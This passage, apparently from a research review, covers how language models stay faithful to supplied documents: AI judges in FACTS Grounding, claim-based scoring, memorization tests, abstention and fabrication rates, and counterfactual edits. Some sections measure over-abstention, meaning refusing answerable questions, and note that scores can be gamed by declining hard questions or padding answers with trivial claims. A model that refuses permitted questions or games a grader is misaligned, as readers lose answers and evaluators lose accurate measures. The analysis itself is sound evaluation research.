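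Even so, some of the errors would matter to a reader. In one example, the trained model correctly identified which model had the second-lowest score in a chart, but drew its box around the text next to the chart.

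## FACTS Grounding: AI judges that compare an answer with its source

The quotation check in *ResearchQA* does not cover anything a model writes in its own words. Most people who ask about a document want an ordinary written answer, which has to be checked by comparing its meaning with the source. FACTS Grounding, a benchmark that Google DeepMind (2024) launched in December 2024, uses AI judges from different companies to make this comparison. The judges check whether the document supports the answer, but not whether the model relied on the document to write it.

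### The documents and the requests

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 1,719 examples, each with a document, a user's request and an instruction to answer from the document alone. People wrote the requests to require long answers, such as summaries, explanations or rewritten versions of the text. The documents come from the web and cover fields such as finance, technology, retail, medicine and law. The team published 860 examples and kept 859 private, which makes it harder for developers to tune a model to the test.

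These documents are not much like research papers. They average about 2,500 tokens, roughly a fifth of the average for papers in *PeerQA*, though the longest has 32,000. One example concerns a medical study comparing pregnancy outcomes in women over 40 and younger women at a French hospital, but the text has only about 2,100 tokens.

The requests are also easier than many questions about papers. The team avoided any that needed expert knowledge, mathematics, complex reasoning or interpretation of the author's intent. A question about whether the invented depression study justifies its conclusion would therefore have been excluded. The team also dropped PDFs that text-recognition software had made unreadable. The benchmark doesn't test whether a model declines to answer when the document lacks the answer, because the writers chose requests that the document could answer.

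### From sentences to a score

The original judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Under the prompt that worked best for Gemini and GPT-4o, the judge must label each sentence of an answer as supported, unsupported, contradictory or not in need of support (a greeting, for example). For each supported sentence, it must also copy an excerpt from the document that fully supports it. Claude did best with a simpler prompt, under which it labels each sentence accurate or inaccurate.

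If one sentence fails the check against the source, the whole answer fails. A judge's score for a model is the percentage of the model's answers that pass, and the model's overall score is the average across the judges. On the public examples, before any further adjustment, Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers scored 90.2% with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge, 83.6% with Claude and 76.0% with GPT-4o.

A model could do well on this measure by giving short, vague answers. For example, if a user asks why a company's revenue fell, the model could reply that the company "faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue". The document supports that reply, but the reply doesn't explain the fall. The judges therefore also decide whether each answer addresses the request, and an answer that doesn't address it counts as a failure.

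In the first version, an answer failed on these grounds only if all three judges agreed, and the filter lowered scores by only 1% to 5%. It removes the most evasive answers, but an answer that leaves out half of a study's findings could still pass.

### How well the judges agree with people

Jacovi and colleagues tested the judges on about 400 answers that people had labelled. A judge that passed every answer would have been right about 85% of the time, because that share of the answers was fully supported. GPT-4o was right only 81% of the time, even with its best prompt.

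The team therefore chose prompts by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for identifying supported and unsupported answers. A judge that passed every answer would score zero on unsupported answers. GPT-4o scored 87.8 on supported answers and 51.5 on unsupported ones, for a macro-F1 of 69.7.

In December 2025, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues introduced a second version of FACTS Grounding in *The FACTS Leaderboard*. It keeps the same documents and requests but uses new judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, and a revised prompt. The researchers tested these judges on 320 other labelled answers. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

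| Judge | Unsupported answers it passed | Supported answers it rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (version 1) | 35 of 62 (56%) | 18 of 344 (5%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (version 1) | 28 of 62 (45%) | 39 of 344 (11%) |
| GPT-4o (version 1) | 20 of 62 (32%) | 59 of 344 (17%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (version 2) | 35 of 68 (51%) | 42 of 252 (17%) |
| GPT-5 (version 2) | 22 of 68 (32%) | 69 of 252 (27%) |

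The new judges look no better than the old ones in this table, but their test set was harder. On the same 320 answers, the old judges passed most of the 68 unsupported ones: Gemini 1.5 Pro passed 58, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 49 and GPT-4o 48. A judge's agreement with people on one set of answers is evidently a poor guide to its agreement on another.

The wording of the judge's prompt matters as much as the choice of model. With one of the rejected prompts, GPT-4o passed 61 of the 62 unsupported answers in the first test. With another, which made it recheck each sentence it had marked as supported against the excerpt it had copied, it passed only 11 of them but also rejected 39% of the supported answers.

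Long answers are harder to judge under an all-or-nothing rule because each sentence is another chance for the judge to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 3% of supported sentences, and its mistakes are independent, a fully supported answer of ten sentences passes 74% of the time, and one of twenty sentences passes 54% of the time.

### What a score of 76 means

According to Google DeepMind's *Evals* page, the new version replaces the original. Cheng and colleagues tested 15 models on it. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 74.2, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash (69.9), GPT-5 (69.6) and Gemini 3 Pro (69.0). Claude Opus 4.5 scored 62.1, and o3, an older OpenAI model, scored 36.2. By March 2026, GPT-5.2 led with 76.2, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026).

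The judges' own errors would account for most of the cases, about one in four, where the leader, GPT-5.2, is marked as adding something unsupported. In the labelled test of the judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 83% of the supported answers and GPT-5 passed 73%. A model whose answers were all fully supported would therefore score about 78 if the judges treated it the same way, only 2 points above GPT-5.2.

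This calculation is rough because the judges' error rates probably differ between models. It implies that a model that never gave a fully supported answer would score about 42, because the judges would wrongly pass about 42% of its answers. But o3 scored 36.2, so either the judges caught more of its errors or many of its answers failed for being evasive. Still, the calculation shows that a score of 76 is not a direct estimate of how often the answers are faithful.

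Scores from the two versions aren't comparable. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding* page lists 87.8 for a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 13.6 points above the model's score in the new version. The preview may have differed from the released model, but both versions use the same documents and requests, so much of the drop probably comes from stricter judging.

*GauntletScore* (2026), which describes a system for checking claims, cites more recent figures from another leaderboard. In October 2026, the company Vectara measured how often recent models from four large American developers, including OpenAI and Google, hallucinated when summarizing supplied documents. The rates ranged from 6.5% for the best model to 19.2% for the worst. Those rates also depend on an automatic checker, and summarizing is a narrower task than answering varied requests.

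### Favouring their own answers, and other errors

FACTS Grounding uses judges from several companies to limit a known bias. Jacovi and colleagues found that models rated their own answers 3.23% higher on average than those of other models. If one of two judges scored a model 3.2 points too high, the model's overall score would rise by 1.6 points. That could reorder the three models that scored between 69.0 and 69.9, which are already too close to separate, but it would not explain the gap between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

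The judges' differences in strictness are larger. GPT-4o gave its own public answers 71.7, a lower score than it gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet or any of the three Gemini models. Averaging across judges evens out such differences if the same judges score every model. But the second version has no judge from Anthropic or xAI, so only Google and OpenAI models can benefit from any preference judges have for their own model family.

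The unsupported answers that judges pass matter more to a reader than small biases between companies. Judges seem to pass unsupported answers partly because the wording is plausible. For example, the recalled values that a support checker missed in Abbas and colleagues' edited passages were still about the right subject. Jacovi and colleagues' results also suggest that judges are too lenient when asked for an overall impression. GPT-4o passed 58 of the 62 unsupported answers when it judged each answer as a whole.

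The FACTS Grounding judges can also miss supporting evidence, even though they receive the whole document. They are language models, and Du and colleagues found that added length alone can make such models less accurate. This may explain some of the cases in which GPT-5 rejected a supported answer. The published agreement figures combine documents of all lengths, so they don't show whether judges would do worse on a full research paper.

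### Splitting an answer into claims

An all-or-nothing verdict treats an answer with one unsupported detail the same as an invented answer. The alternative is to split the answer into claims and report the share that the source supports. *FActScore* (2023) made this approach popular. It uses atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information, and the score for an answer is

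score = number of atomic facts the source supports / number of atomic facts.

A model's score is the average over the questions it answers, so a model can raise its score by declining difficult questions or writing less, as *FActScore* acknowledges.

*OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, lists three assumptions behind the measure: whether the source supports a fact is beyond dispute, every fact counts equally, and the pieces of information in the source don't conflict or overlap. Research papers often break all three. People can reasonably disagree about whether "may help" supports a claim that a test is useful, a wrong conclusion does more harm than a wrong patient count, and an abstract sometimes contains claims that the results section doesn't justify.

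Later graders often give half credit for partial support:

score = (supported + 0.5 × partly supported) / all claims.

Suppose a model summarizes the invented depression study in five claims.

| Claim in the answer | What the paper says | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 120 patients took the drug for eight weeks | The same | Supported |
| They had a blood test in week two | The same | Supported |
| The test correctly predicted whether 81% of them would recover | The same | Supported |
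| The authors conclude that it helps doctors change prescriptions | It "may help" | Partly supported |
| Antidepressants usually take several weeks to work | Nothing | True, but absent |

The score is (3 + 0.5)/5 = 0.70. *FActScore* gives no half credit, so the score would be 0.60 if the grader counted the fourth claim as unsupported. The answer would fail under FACTS Grounding's rule.

All these scores depend on how much else the answer contains. If the model added five obvious statements that the paper supports, such as that the patients had depression, the score would rise from 0.70 to 0.85 even though the model had corrected nothing.

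### How outside knowledge returns through the judge

The score also depends on whether the judge counts common knowledge as supported. *WINSYN* (Sutradhar, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026) uses the half-credit formula to grade answers about simulated workplace emails, and its prompt instructs the judge to mark "common knowledge or trivially true statements" as supported. If a judge following that instruction considered the last claim in the table, the remark about antidepressants, common knowledge, it would count it as a fourth supported claim, and the score would rise to (4 + 0.5)/5 = 0.90.

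The paper still doesn't mention how long antidepressants take to work. To decide that the claim is common knowledge, the judge has to use what it learned in training, which is the kind of outside knowledge the answer was supposed to exclude. A judge with more medical knowledge would probably accept more claims that aren't in the paper. If the study were famous, the judge might even treat the 74% from the later trial as common knowledge.

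In Sutradhar and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.4 both wrote the answers and judged them. It is likely to recognize a fact it added from memory as true, so as a judge it may miss that the fact isn't in the source. The answers scored between 0.88 and 0.93 for faithfulness, but that score combines claims found in the emails with claims passed as common knowledge.

The rule distorts the results less in their study than it would in a test of source-restricted answering, because faithfulness makes up only 15% of their final score. The difference between 0.70 and 0.90 changes that score by 0.03. They also compare each answer with the emails the system retrieved, so a claim that appears only in an email the search missed counts as unsupported.

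A judge needs some outside knowledge to understand a text, such as enough arithmetic to recognize 97 out of 120 as about 81%. The main prompt for FACTS Grounding forbids judges to use world knowledge "unless it is truly trivial". A clearer rule would let the judge use general knowledge to interpret the paper but not to approve new facts. Reporting common-knowledge claims as a separate category would also let readers calculate the score with those claims counted as either supported or unsupported.

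### Checkers built for single claims

Running a large judge on every claim is expensive. In 2024, Tang, Laban and Durrett introduced MiniCheck, an early attempt at a cheaper checker that compares claims with documents. Their LLM-AggreFact, a public collection of claims, documents and human labels, became a standard test for such checkers.

*GauntletScore*, from November 2026, matches the best published checkers on that test. It breaks each claim into parts and asks more than one independent reader a specific question about each part. For the claim that a medical test correctly predicted whether 81% of patients would recover, one part might be the percentage and another what the test predicted. Checking the parts separately makes a checker less likely to pass a claim just because most of it is right.

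The evaluation was also stricter than many because its developers froze the system before giving it any test claims, ran each claim only once and published every prediction.

A checker's agreement with people also depends on what it has to judge. In the medical experiment on exact quotations, an AI judge compared one claim at a time with its evidence, and it agreed with two people about as well as they agreed with each other. In FACTS Grounding, the judge gives a verdict on a whole answer, so both the judge and a person checking the same answer have more chances to overlook something.

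### People let errors through too

Every agreement figure so far was calculated by treating the human labels as correct. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, tested whether they are. In most collections of labelled summaries, one unsupported sentence is supposed to make the whole summary unfaithful. The researchers suspected that annotators instead pass a summary when most of it is right.

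They used four collections, each with a single label per summary, and had five open models judge every sentence separately as 1 (supported) or 0. They then combined each summary's sentence scores by taking either the minimum, which follows the strict rule, or the mean, which gives partial credit. For a three-sentence summary with one unsupported sentence, the minimum is 0 and the mean is 0.67. If annotators follow the strict rule, their labels should correlate better with the minimum.

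The table gives these correlations for Qwen3-32B, the most accurate of the five models. The last two columns cover summaries that were labeled faithful but in which all five models flagged at least one sentence. An annotator checked the flagged sentences in up to 25 of these summaries per collection.

| Collection | Correlation with minimum | Correlation with mean | "Faithful" summaries flagged by all five | Flagged sentences confirmed as unfaithful |
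|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 0.39 | 0.41 | 2% | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact-Other | 0.19 | 0.24 | 40% | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 0.40 | 0.41 | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 0.39 | 0.47 | 14% | 24 of 27 |

On AggreFact-Other and HaluEval, the mean correlated better with the labels for all five models. On the other two collections it did so for only three of the five, and the differences were mostly small. But a small difference doesn't rule out the bias, because in a simulation based on AggreFact-CNN, the two correlations differed by only 0.03 even when 60% of the labels came from averaging.

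The correlations alone could be misleading, because one wrongly flagged sentence changes the minimum to 0 but barely changes the mean. Model errors would therefore make the minimum look worse even if people followed the strict rule. To check for this, Zhang and colleagues calculated how many errors their test could tolerate and had a person label 492 sentences without seeing the models' verdicts. Qwen3-32B disagreed with that person on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the collection, and all five models stayed within the calculated error limits.

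The confirmed errors are more direct evidence. Across the four collections, the annotator agreed that 61 of the 78 flagged sentences were unfaithful. If the sample is typical and errors are spread evenly between summaries, roughly three in ten of the "faithful" summaries in AggreFact-Other would contain an error. But the annotator reviewed only sentences that the models had flagged, which may have encouraged agreement.

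HaluEval is weaker evidence about annotators because many of the errors in it were leftover website text in reference summaries from a news collection. Those errors may come from how the dataset was built rather than from people forgiving mistakes in summaries they had read.

Labelling each sentence separately does not solve the problem, because a sentence can contain several claims. The team repeated the test on two collections with human labels for each sentence, but had models judge the claims within each sentence. For every model and both collections, the mean again matched the human labels better than the minimum did. A manual check also found unsupported claims in sentences that people had labelled faithful.

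This affects how to read the results for automatic checkers, because AggreFact-CNN and AggreFact-Other are both parts of LLM-AggreFact, the test on which *GauntletScore* matches the best systems. A checker loses a point if it finds a real error that the annotators missed, while a checker that also misses the error gains one. Similarly, FACTS Grounding's judges may have been correct to reject some of the answers labelled as supported. If so, the judges are better than their agreement scores suggest, and a faithful model could score above 78.

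Human labels would be a better standard if annotators judged each claim separately, cited any passage that supports it, and left software to apply the strict rule. This would take longer, but it would keep annotators from relying on their overall impression of the answer.

### Findings that become too general

Overgeneralization is a common error in summaries of research, and it is easy to miss because the summary may get every number right. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Even when asked to be accurate, ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralized the findings in 26% to 73% of cases. The odds of a broad generalization were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries by people. These models are now old, so the percentages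 may not hold for current ones.

Small changes in grammar can make a summary claim more than its source does. The invented paper reports that the blood test "correctly predicted recovery for 97 of the 120 patients". A summary might say that the test "correctly predicts recovery for 81% of patients with depression". The figure is the same, but the present tense and the missing reference to the study turn a result about 120 people into a claim about everyone with the condition. A judge that checks only for a matching number and topic would probably pass the summary.

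FACTS Grounding provides little evidence of how often judges make this mistake, because its requests don't require expert knowledge or interpreting an author's intent. Human labels may not help much either, since Zhang and colleagues found overstatement, among other errors, in summaries labelled faithful.

Splitting the answer into claims can even hide the problem. If a model writes, "In a study with no comparison group, 81% of the test's predictions were correct, which shows that the drug works," a program might extract three claims: the study had no comparison group, 81% of the predictions were correct, and the drug works. The first two pass and the third fails, so the answer scores 0.67. If the model leaves out the lack of a comparison group and says only that "the test's predictions were 81% correct", the answer scores 1. None of these formulas lowers the score when the answer omits a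 limitation that the paper states, so a grader would need a separate list of the limitations that a good answer has to mention.

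## Missing evidence: what models say when the paper does not contain the answer

When the document lacks the answer, a model can decline, make up an answer or supply one from memory. FACTS Grounding doesn't test which of these it does. Answering from memory depends on how much the model already knows about the paper, which researchers have started to measure.

### What models know from a title alone

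*FrontierOR* (2026) is a benchmark in which models write programs for planning and scheduling problems from 180 research papers. To test whether models remembered the published solutions, *FrontierOR* gave twelve models only the title of each paper and asked them to describe the problem and the algorithm. Another model, which had the full paper, judged whether the description contained accurate details that would be hard to infer from the title.

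Claude Fable 5 gave such details for 103 of the 180 papers (57.2%), Gemini 3.1 Pro for 30, GPT-5.6-Sol for 29 and Claude Opus 4.6 for 25. No other model did so for more than 17. In total, 106 papers seemed familiar to at least one of the twelve models, and Fable 5 gave details for all but three of these. The other 74 seemed unfamiliar to every model.

These counts are rough. A single AI judge decided how much each title reveals, and the audit had no control, such as invented titles, to measure how often a good guess passes. A model that readily describes a paper it half remembers will also score higher than a cautious one, so willingness to answer may explain part of Fable 5's lead.

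Familiarity made little difference to the programming tasks. Without the 103 papers, the share of test cases in which Fable 5's program found a good solution fell only from 60% to 57%. This result may not carry over to question answering, where remembering a single number from a paper can be enough, because writing a working program takes much more than remembering the paper.

Liu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaScientist*, ran a similar check by giving five models the titles of ten papers published since January 2026. No model recognised any of them. GPT-OSS-120B came out in August 2025 and could not have been trained on the papers. The other four models came out between March and May 2026, and training data usually ends some months before a model's release. Ten papers is also a small sample, since a model that could recognise a quarter of such papers by title would still have about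 a 6% chance of recognising none of the ten. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a title may fail to bring up something the model has memorised.

Wang, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *SCALAR*, gave two older models, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o, the text of papers from the machine learning conference ICLR up to a citation, and checked whether the cited author's name appeared in the next 20 tokens. Both models often produced the right name for papers from the earlier conferences, but much less often for papers from 2025, which came too late for their training data.

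Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had memorized the earlier papers. Memorization is probably part of the explanation, but newer papers also cite newer work, so the models' training data may also have contained less about the cited papers. A model can name the inventor of a famous method even if the paper that cites it was not in the training data.

### What a closed-book test can prove

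A single correct answer in a closed-book test may be luck, especially on a yes/no question, where a random guess is right half the time. Comparing the model's score on many questions with the score expected from guessing shows more clearly whether it did better than chance.

A failure on a closed-book test is harder to interpret. If a reader asks about the blood test in the invented depression study without supplying the paper, the model may be unable to identify the study. Given the paper with only the results missing, it might recognise the study from the title, the authors' names and the 120 patients, and recall the 81%. A closed-book test can therefore miss knowledge that the paper would bring out. The model may also decline to answer out of caution, even though it could produce the figure if pressed.

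If a model fails a closed-book test, it is less likely to be answering from memory when it has the paper, but the test doesn't rule this out. A stronger test is to give the model the document with only the answer removed.

### The same question with and without the evidence

In *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, Zhang and colleagues created 3,344 pairs of texts to test this. Each pair comes with a question that only one of its texts answers. In one pair, the question is when Massachusetts first required children to go to school. The first text mentions "the beginnings of compulsory education in Massachusetts in 1852", and the second leaves out "in Massachusetts in 1852". The rest of the paragraph is the same in both and contains the dates of four court cases, which a model could wrongly give as the answer.

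The texts are general-knowledge passages rather than research papers. For 1,000 questions that need more than one passage, the team replaced one of those passages with an irrelevant one. For the other questions, a language model rewrote the passage to remove the answer, and two postgraduate students checked the result. They kept 762 of 1,000 rewrites in one set and 791 of 1,000 in another. The team used the 791 questions twice, once with a true passage and once with a passage in which the key fact was false.

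The students thus rejected more than a fifth of the rewrites. Removing a fact from a research paper would probably be harder, because the same result can appear in the abstract, a table and the discussion. A distillation study in the next section also deletes evidence.

All the models were told to answer only from the text and to say "I don't know" if the text was not enough. An AI judge then sorted their replies into correct answers, wrong answers and refusals. Suppose a model gives these replies to ten questions.

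| Number of questions | Reply with the evidence | Reply without the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Correct | Declines |
| 1 | Wrong | Declines |
| 2 | Correct | Correct |
| 1 | Correct | Wrong |
| 2 | Declines | Declines |

Zhang and colleagues define five measures, shown here with the model's scores.

| Measure | What it counts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Over-answering | Any answer without the evidence | 3/10 |
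| Leakage | A correct answer without the evidence | 2/10 |
| Over-abstention | A refusal with the evidence | 2/10 |
| Decision faithfulness | An answer with the evidence and a refusal without it | 5/10 |
| Strict faithfulness | A correct answer with the evidence and a refusal without it | 4/10 |

This model answers 7 of the 10 questions correctly with the evidence and declines to answer 7 of the 10 without it, but it does both for only 4 questions, so two separate tests would make it look better.

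Strict faithfulness partly measures how much a model relies on the text, because the model's reply has to change when the text does. However, it shows only that the decision to answer depends on the text. A model could check that the passage gives a date, answer with the date it recalls from training, and still pass.

### Most models answer too often

Over-answering was the more common error for most of the 39 models. The table gives average percentages for some of them. Some Qwen models can reason at length before answering, and the team tested them with this mode on and off.

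| Model | Over-answering | Over-abstention | Decision faithfulness | Strict faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning on | 17.3 | 8.6 | 74.7 | 64.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 23.0 | 7.5 | 69.9 | 57.6 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 16.9 | 18.1 | 66.8 | 55.7 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, reasoning off | 27.9 | 6.4 | 66.3 | 55.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.6 | 7.7 | 60.7 | 49.5 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, reasoning on | 56.6 | 2.1 | 41.7 | 33.8 |
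| Olmo 3 7B | 12.2 | 48.4 | 41.7 | 32.4 |

Even the best model, Qwen3.5-9B, handled fewer than two thirds of the pairs correctly. Qwen3.6-27B with reasoning on and Olmo 3 7B have the same decision score, but Qwen3.6-27B answers too often, while Olmo 3 7B declines too often. All 39 models are open and have at most 70 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the strongest commercial models.

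Turning on reasoning increased over-answering in ten of the twelve Qwen models that the team tested both ways, and doubled it in Qwen3.6-27B. Qwen3.5-9B was a clear exception, with over-answering falling from 32% to 17%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training causes the increase, because it often rewards correct answers and treats an appropriate refusal as a mistake, but they didn't test this directly.

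Average leakage ranged from 5.8% for the Olmo models to 14.7% for the Llama models, and within most families the larger models leaked more. In every family, leakage made up less than half of over-answering, so most answers given without evidence did not match the reference answer.

The leakage score can be too low or too high. One question asks for the singer Camila Cabello's native language, which the altered passage gives as Catalan. Llama 3.3 70B answered "Catalan" when the passage included the sentence with that fact. Without the sentence, it answered "Spanish", which is true. But the reference answer is "Catalan", so "Spanish" is counted as wrong rather than as leakage. The set with false facts makes up a quarter of each average, so the averages are probably too low.

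The same study supports this. Zhang and colleagues trained a small Llama model only on answerable questions, and it then answered almost everything. On the same questions, its leakage was 30.0% for the set with true facts but 1.8% for the set with false ones.

The passage also says that Cabello was born in Havana. A model could infer "Spanish" from that without remembering anything about her, and in the version with true facts this inference would count as leakage. Similarly, if a research paper names a hospital in Lyon but doesn't give the patients' nationality, "French" is a reasonable guess that the paper doesn't support.

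### Questions about missing figures

OpenAI ran a simpler version of this test by removing the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts from scientific papers. According to its August 2025 announcement of GPT-5, the earlier model o3 still gave confident answers 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

The drop shows that newer models can be much better at noticing a missing image. But a question about a chart with no chart attached is an easy case. Software that converts PDFs to text may drop a figure but keep its caption and a paragraph that discusses the trend. The model then has related material to build an answer from, as it does with many of the unanswerable *PeerQA* questions, and the 9% may not hold in such cases. The test also doesn't measure how often the models wrongly decline when the image is present.

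### Made-up documents and 172 billion tokens

Models also invent answers when they have no memorized facts to draw on. Roig (2026), of Kamiwaza AI, tested this in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* by filling a database with generated facts and using templates, rather than a language model, to turn them into readable documents. Because the database contains every answer, software can mark the replies without an AI judge.

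Some of the questions are traps that ask about something in none of the documents, or about a detail that a particular document leaves out. The fabrication rate is the share of trap questions that a model gets wrong by supplying an answer.

Roig tested 35 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with documents totalling 32,000, 128,000 or 200,000 tokens. Each model ran eight times at each of four temperatures, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token. The runs used 172 billion tokens, about 99% of them input that the models processed repeatedly. This repetition makes the rates more precise but doesn't add variety to the documents.

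The table gives each model's lowest fabrication rate across all temperatures. A dash means Roig didn't test the model at that length.

| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.2% | 3.2% | – |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 6.4% | 7.4% | – |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.0% | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.0% | 13.8% | 69.5% |
| GLM 4.7 | 16.3% | 10.4% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 26.5% | 30.6% | – |
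| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.5% | 56.7% | – |

The median model fabricated answers to about a quarter of the trap questions at the shortest length. Model size did not reliably predict how often a model fabricated, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 did worse than both the 405-billion version and the 8-billion one (40.0%). These models are no longer the newest, and GLM and Qwen have since released several successors.

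Roig concludes that fabrication rises steeply with length, but the effect varied by model. GLM 4.6 went from one of the better models to the worst at 200,000 tokens, while several of the best models changed little between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, and GLM 4.7 improved. No model stayed below 10% at 200,000 tokens, but that result covers only eleven models and leaves out GLM 4.5, the best at both shorter lengths.

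The first column is the most relevant to questions about a single paper. Even the shortest setting is nearly three times as long as the average paper in *PeerQA*, but documents made from templates are more uniform than papers, where a missing detail often has something similar nearby.

Finding facts and admitting that they are missing turned out to be separate abilities. GLM 4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick scored similarly on questions whose answer was in a single document (97.7% and 96.7%), but in the same runs GLM 4.5 fabricated answers to 1.9% of the trap questions and Maverick to 28.7%. A benchmark without unanswerable questions, such as *RPC-Bench*, could not distinguish two models like these.

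A higher temperature led to less fabrication in 48 of the 90 combinations of model, length and hardware that Roig compared, although developers often set the temperature to zero hoping for more reliable answers. The choice of model made far more difference than the temperature.

### What too many refusals cost

In the paired test, over-abstention ranged from 1.0% for a small Qwen model to 48.4% for Olmo 3 7B. In the full-text tests on research papers described earlier, models wrongly declined 13% to 25% of the answerable questions.

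How much caution is worthwhile depends on what share of the questions have no answer. About a tenth of the questions in QASPER have none, compared with half in the paired test. Suppose a reader asks 100 questions, 10 of which the papers can't answer, and two models make errors at the rates from the paired test.

| | Unsupported answers (of 10 unanswerable) | Wrong refusals (of 90 answerable) | Share of refusals that are right |
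|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, reasoning off | 2.8 | 5.8 | 56% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 1.7 | 16.2 | 34% |

Choosing the more cautious Olmo model would avoid about one unsupported answer and lose about ten supported ones. If half the questions had no answer in the text, the reader would lose only about one supported answer for each unsupported one avoided. The rates for research papers may be quite different, but the trade-off would still depend on the share of questions that have no answer.

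The last column matters to anyone who acts on a refusal. If the Olmo model answered that a paper didn't contain something, it would be wrong about two times out of three. Someone tabulating forty trials might enter "not reported" for each refusal, and the wrong entries would be easy to miss because they have no quotation or number to check.

A model's outside knowledge can lead it to refuse questions as well as to give unsupported answers. With reasoning off, Qwen3-8B declined 13.9% of the questions when the passage contained the true fact, but 45.8% when it contained a false one. Both versions of the passage answered the question, so the model was probably reacting to the conflict with what it had learned in training. A model might also decline to answer from a paper whose result is surprising but correct, although the study didn't test this.

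Training can reduce both errors when it mixes answerable and unanswerable questions. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with different shares of answerable questions and tested it on questions that need one passage. With only unanswerable examples, it declined 80% of the answerable test questions and got none of the pairs right. With only answerable examples, it answered nearly every question, whether or not the passage contained the answer. An equal mix reduced over-answering to 13% and over-abstention to 11%, and raised strict faithfulness from 39.5% before training to 73.4%.

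The answerable and unanswerable training examples also have to resemble each other. In another experiment, all the answerable examples needed several passages and all the unanswerable ones needed one. After training, the model declined 62% of the answerable one-passage questions and answered 63% of the unanswerable questions that needed several. It had apparently learned to recognise the type of question instead of checking the text, much as the QASPER model that never saw a paper learned to reply "Unanswerable". The same shortcut can raise a model's score on a test of abstention if the unanswerable questions differ in style from the rest. Using each question both with and without its evidence prevents this.

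## Edited papers: whether the answer changes when the evidence does

Deleting a fact from a document shows whether a model detects that the fact is missing, but not whether its answers come from the text. A counterfactual document, in which the fact is changed instead, tests this more directly. If the invented depression study is edited to report the blood test's accuracy as 64% instead of 81%, a model that relies on the paper will answer 64%.

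Editing a fixed passage also helps separate reading errors from search errors. When a retrieval system gets an ordinary question wrong, the search may have found the wrong passage, or the model may have ignored the right one. *FIDES* (2026), which presents a way to make models follow retrieved evidence, keeps the passage the same apart from one edit, so a change in the score can't come from the search.

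### Swapped names and school science

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) ran an early version of the test in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. Their program took questions whose answer was a name, date or number and replaced every mention of that answer in the supporting passage. In a passage about the United States declaring war on Germany in 1917, it changed "Germany" to "Taiwan". When asked whom the US fought in the First World War, the model still answered "Germany".

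Longpre and colleagues counted only questions that the model got right with the unedited passage, and calculated

memorization ratio = old answers / (old answers + new answers).

Suppose a model gives the old answer to 20 of 100 such questions, the new answer to 50 and something else to 30. The ratio is 20/70, or 29%. It leaves out the 30 other answers, although these are failures too. For example, when a passage stated that "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile", one model answered "the oiled bird", which matches neither the passage nor the original answer, "The Crazy Chicken".

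The ratio depended heavily on training. It was 27% on questions whose answers had appeared in the training set, but 1.5% on questions with new answers. On the first group, it also rose with model size, from under 15% at 60 million parameters to at least 50% at 11 billion. Better training passages reduced it. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports ratios below 3.6% and 8.5% on two question sets for a model trained with many passages per question. Models apparently learn to rely on documents when the documents they train with are useful.

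Some of the apparent failures came from clumsy swaps. People judged 84% of the swapped passages fluent, compared with 98% of the originals, and found the intended answer in 82% of the swapped passages, compared with 91% of the originals.

*FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to write false evidence for about 1,000 multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. For each question, the model wrote several paragraphs supporting a wrong answer, such as that wood is magnetic. The tested models were instructed to use only the information provided. GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the questions correctly without any text, and scored 47.5% with the false text.

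The 96.3% is the share of answers that were true, while the 47.5% is the share that matched the false text. A model that ignored the text would score near zero on the second measure, so GPT-4o followed the text about half the time. People found the text's answer for 95% of a sample of the questions.

GPT-4o is now an old model, and the newer models in Jeripity Venkata's experiment nearly always followed a false sentence when told to use only the document. But that experiment used single sentences on subjects such as who directed a film, and a false claim about a film's director is more plausible than a claim that wood is magnetic.

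### Five versions of one paper

In *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made similar edits to research papers, which neither of these tests used. They took the papers from QASPER and PeerQA and chose questions with answers that a program can mark, such as a name, a number, "yes" or "no", a comparison or a short list.

Each edit replaces one decisive fact with another of the same kind. A gain of 4.2 points might become one of 2.4, "improves" might become "degrades", or one method's name might replace another's. The edit changes the evidence that QASPER's and PeerQA's annotators marked, together with any sentences that depend on it. The question and the rest of the paper stay the same.

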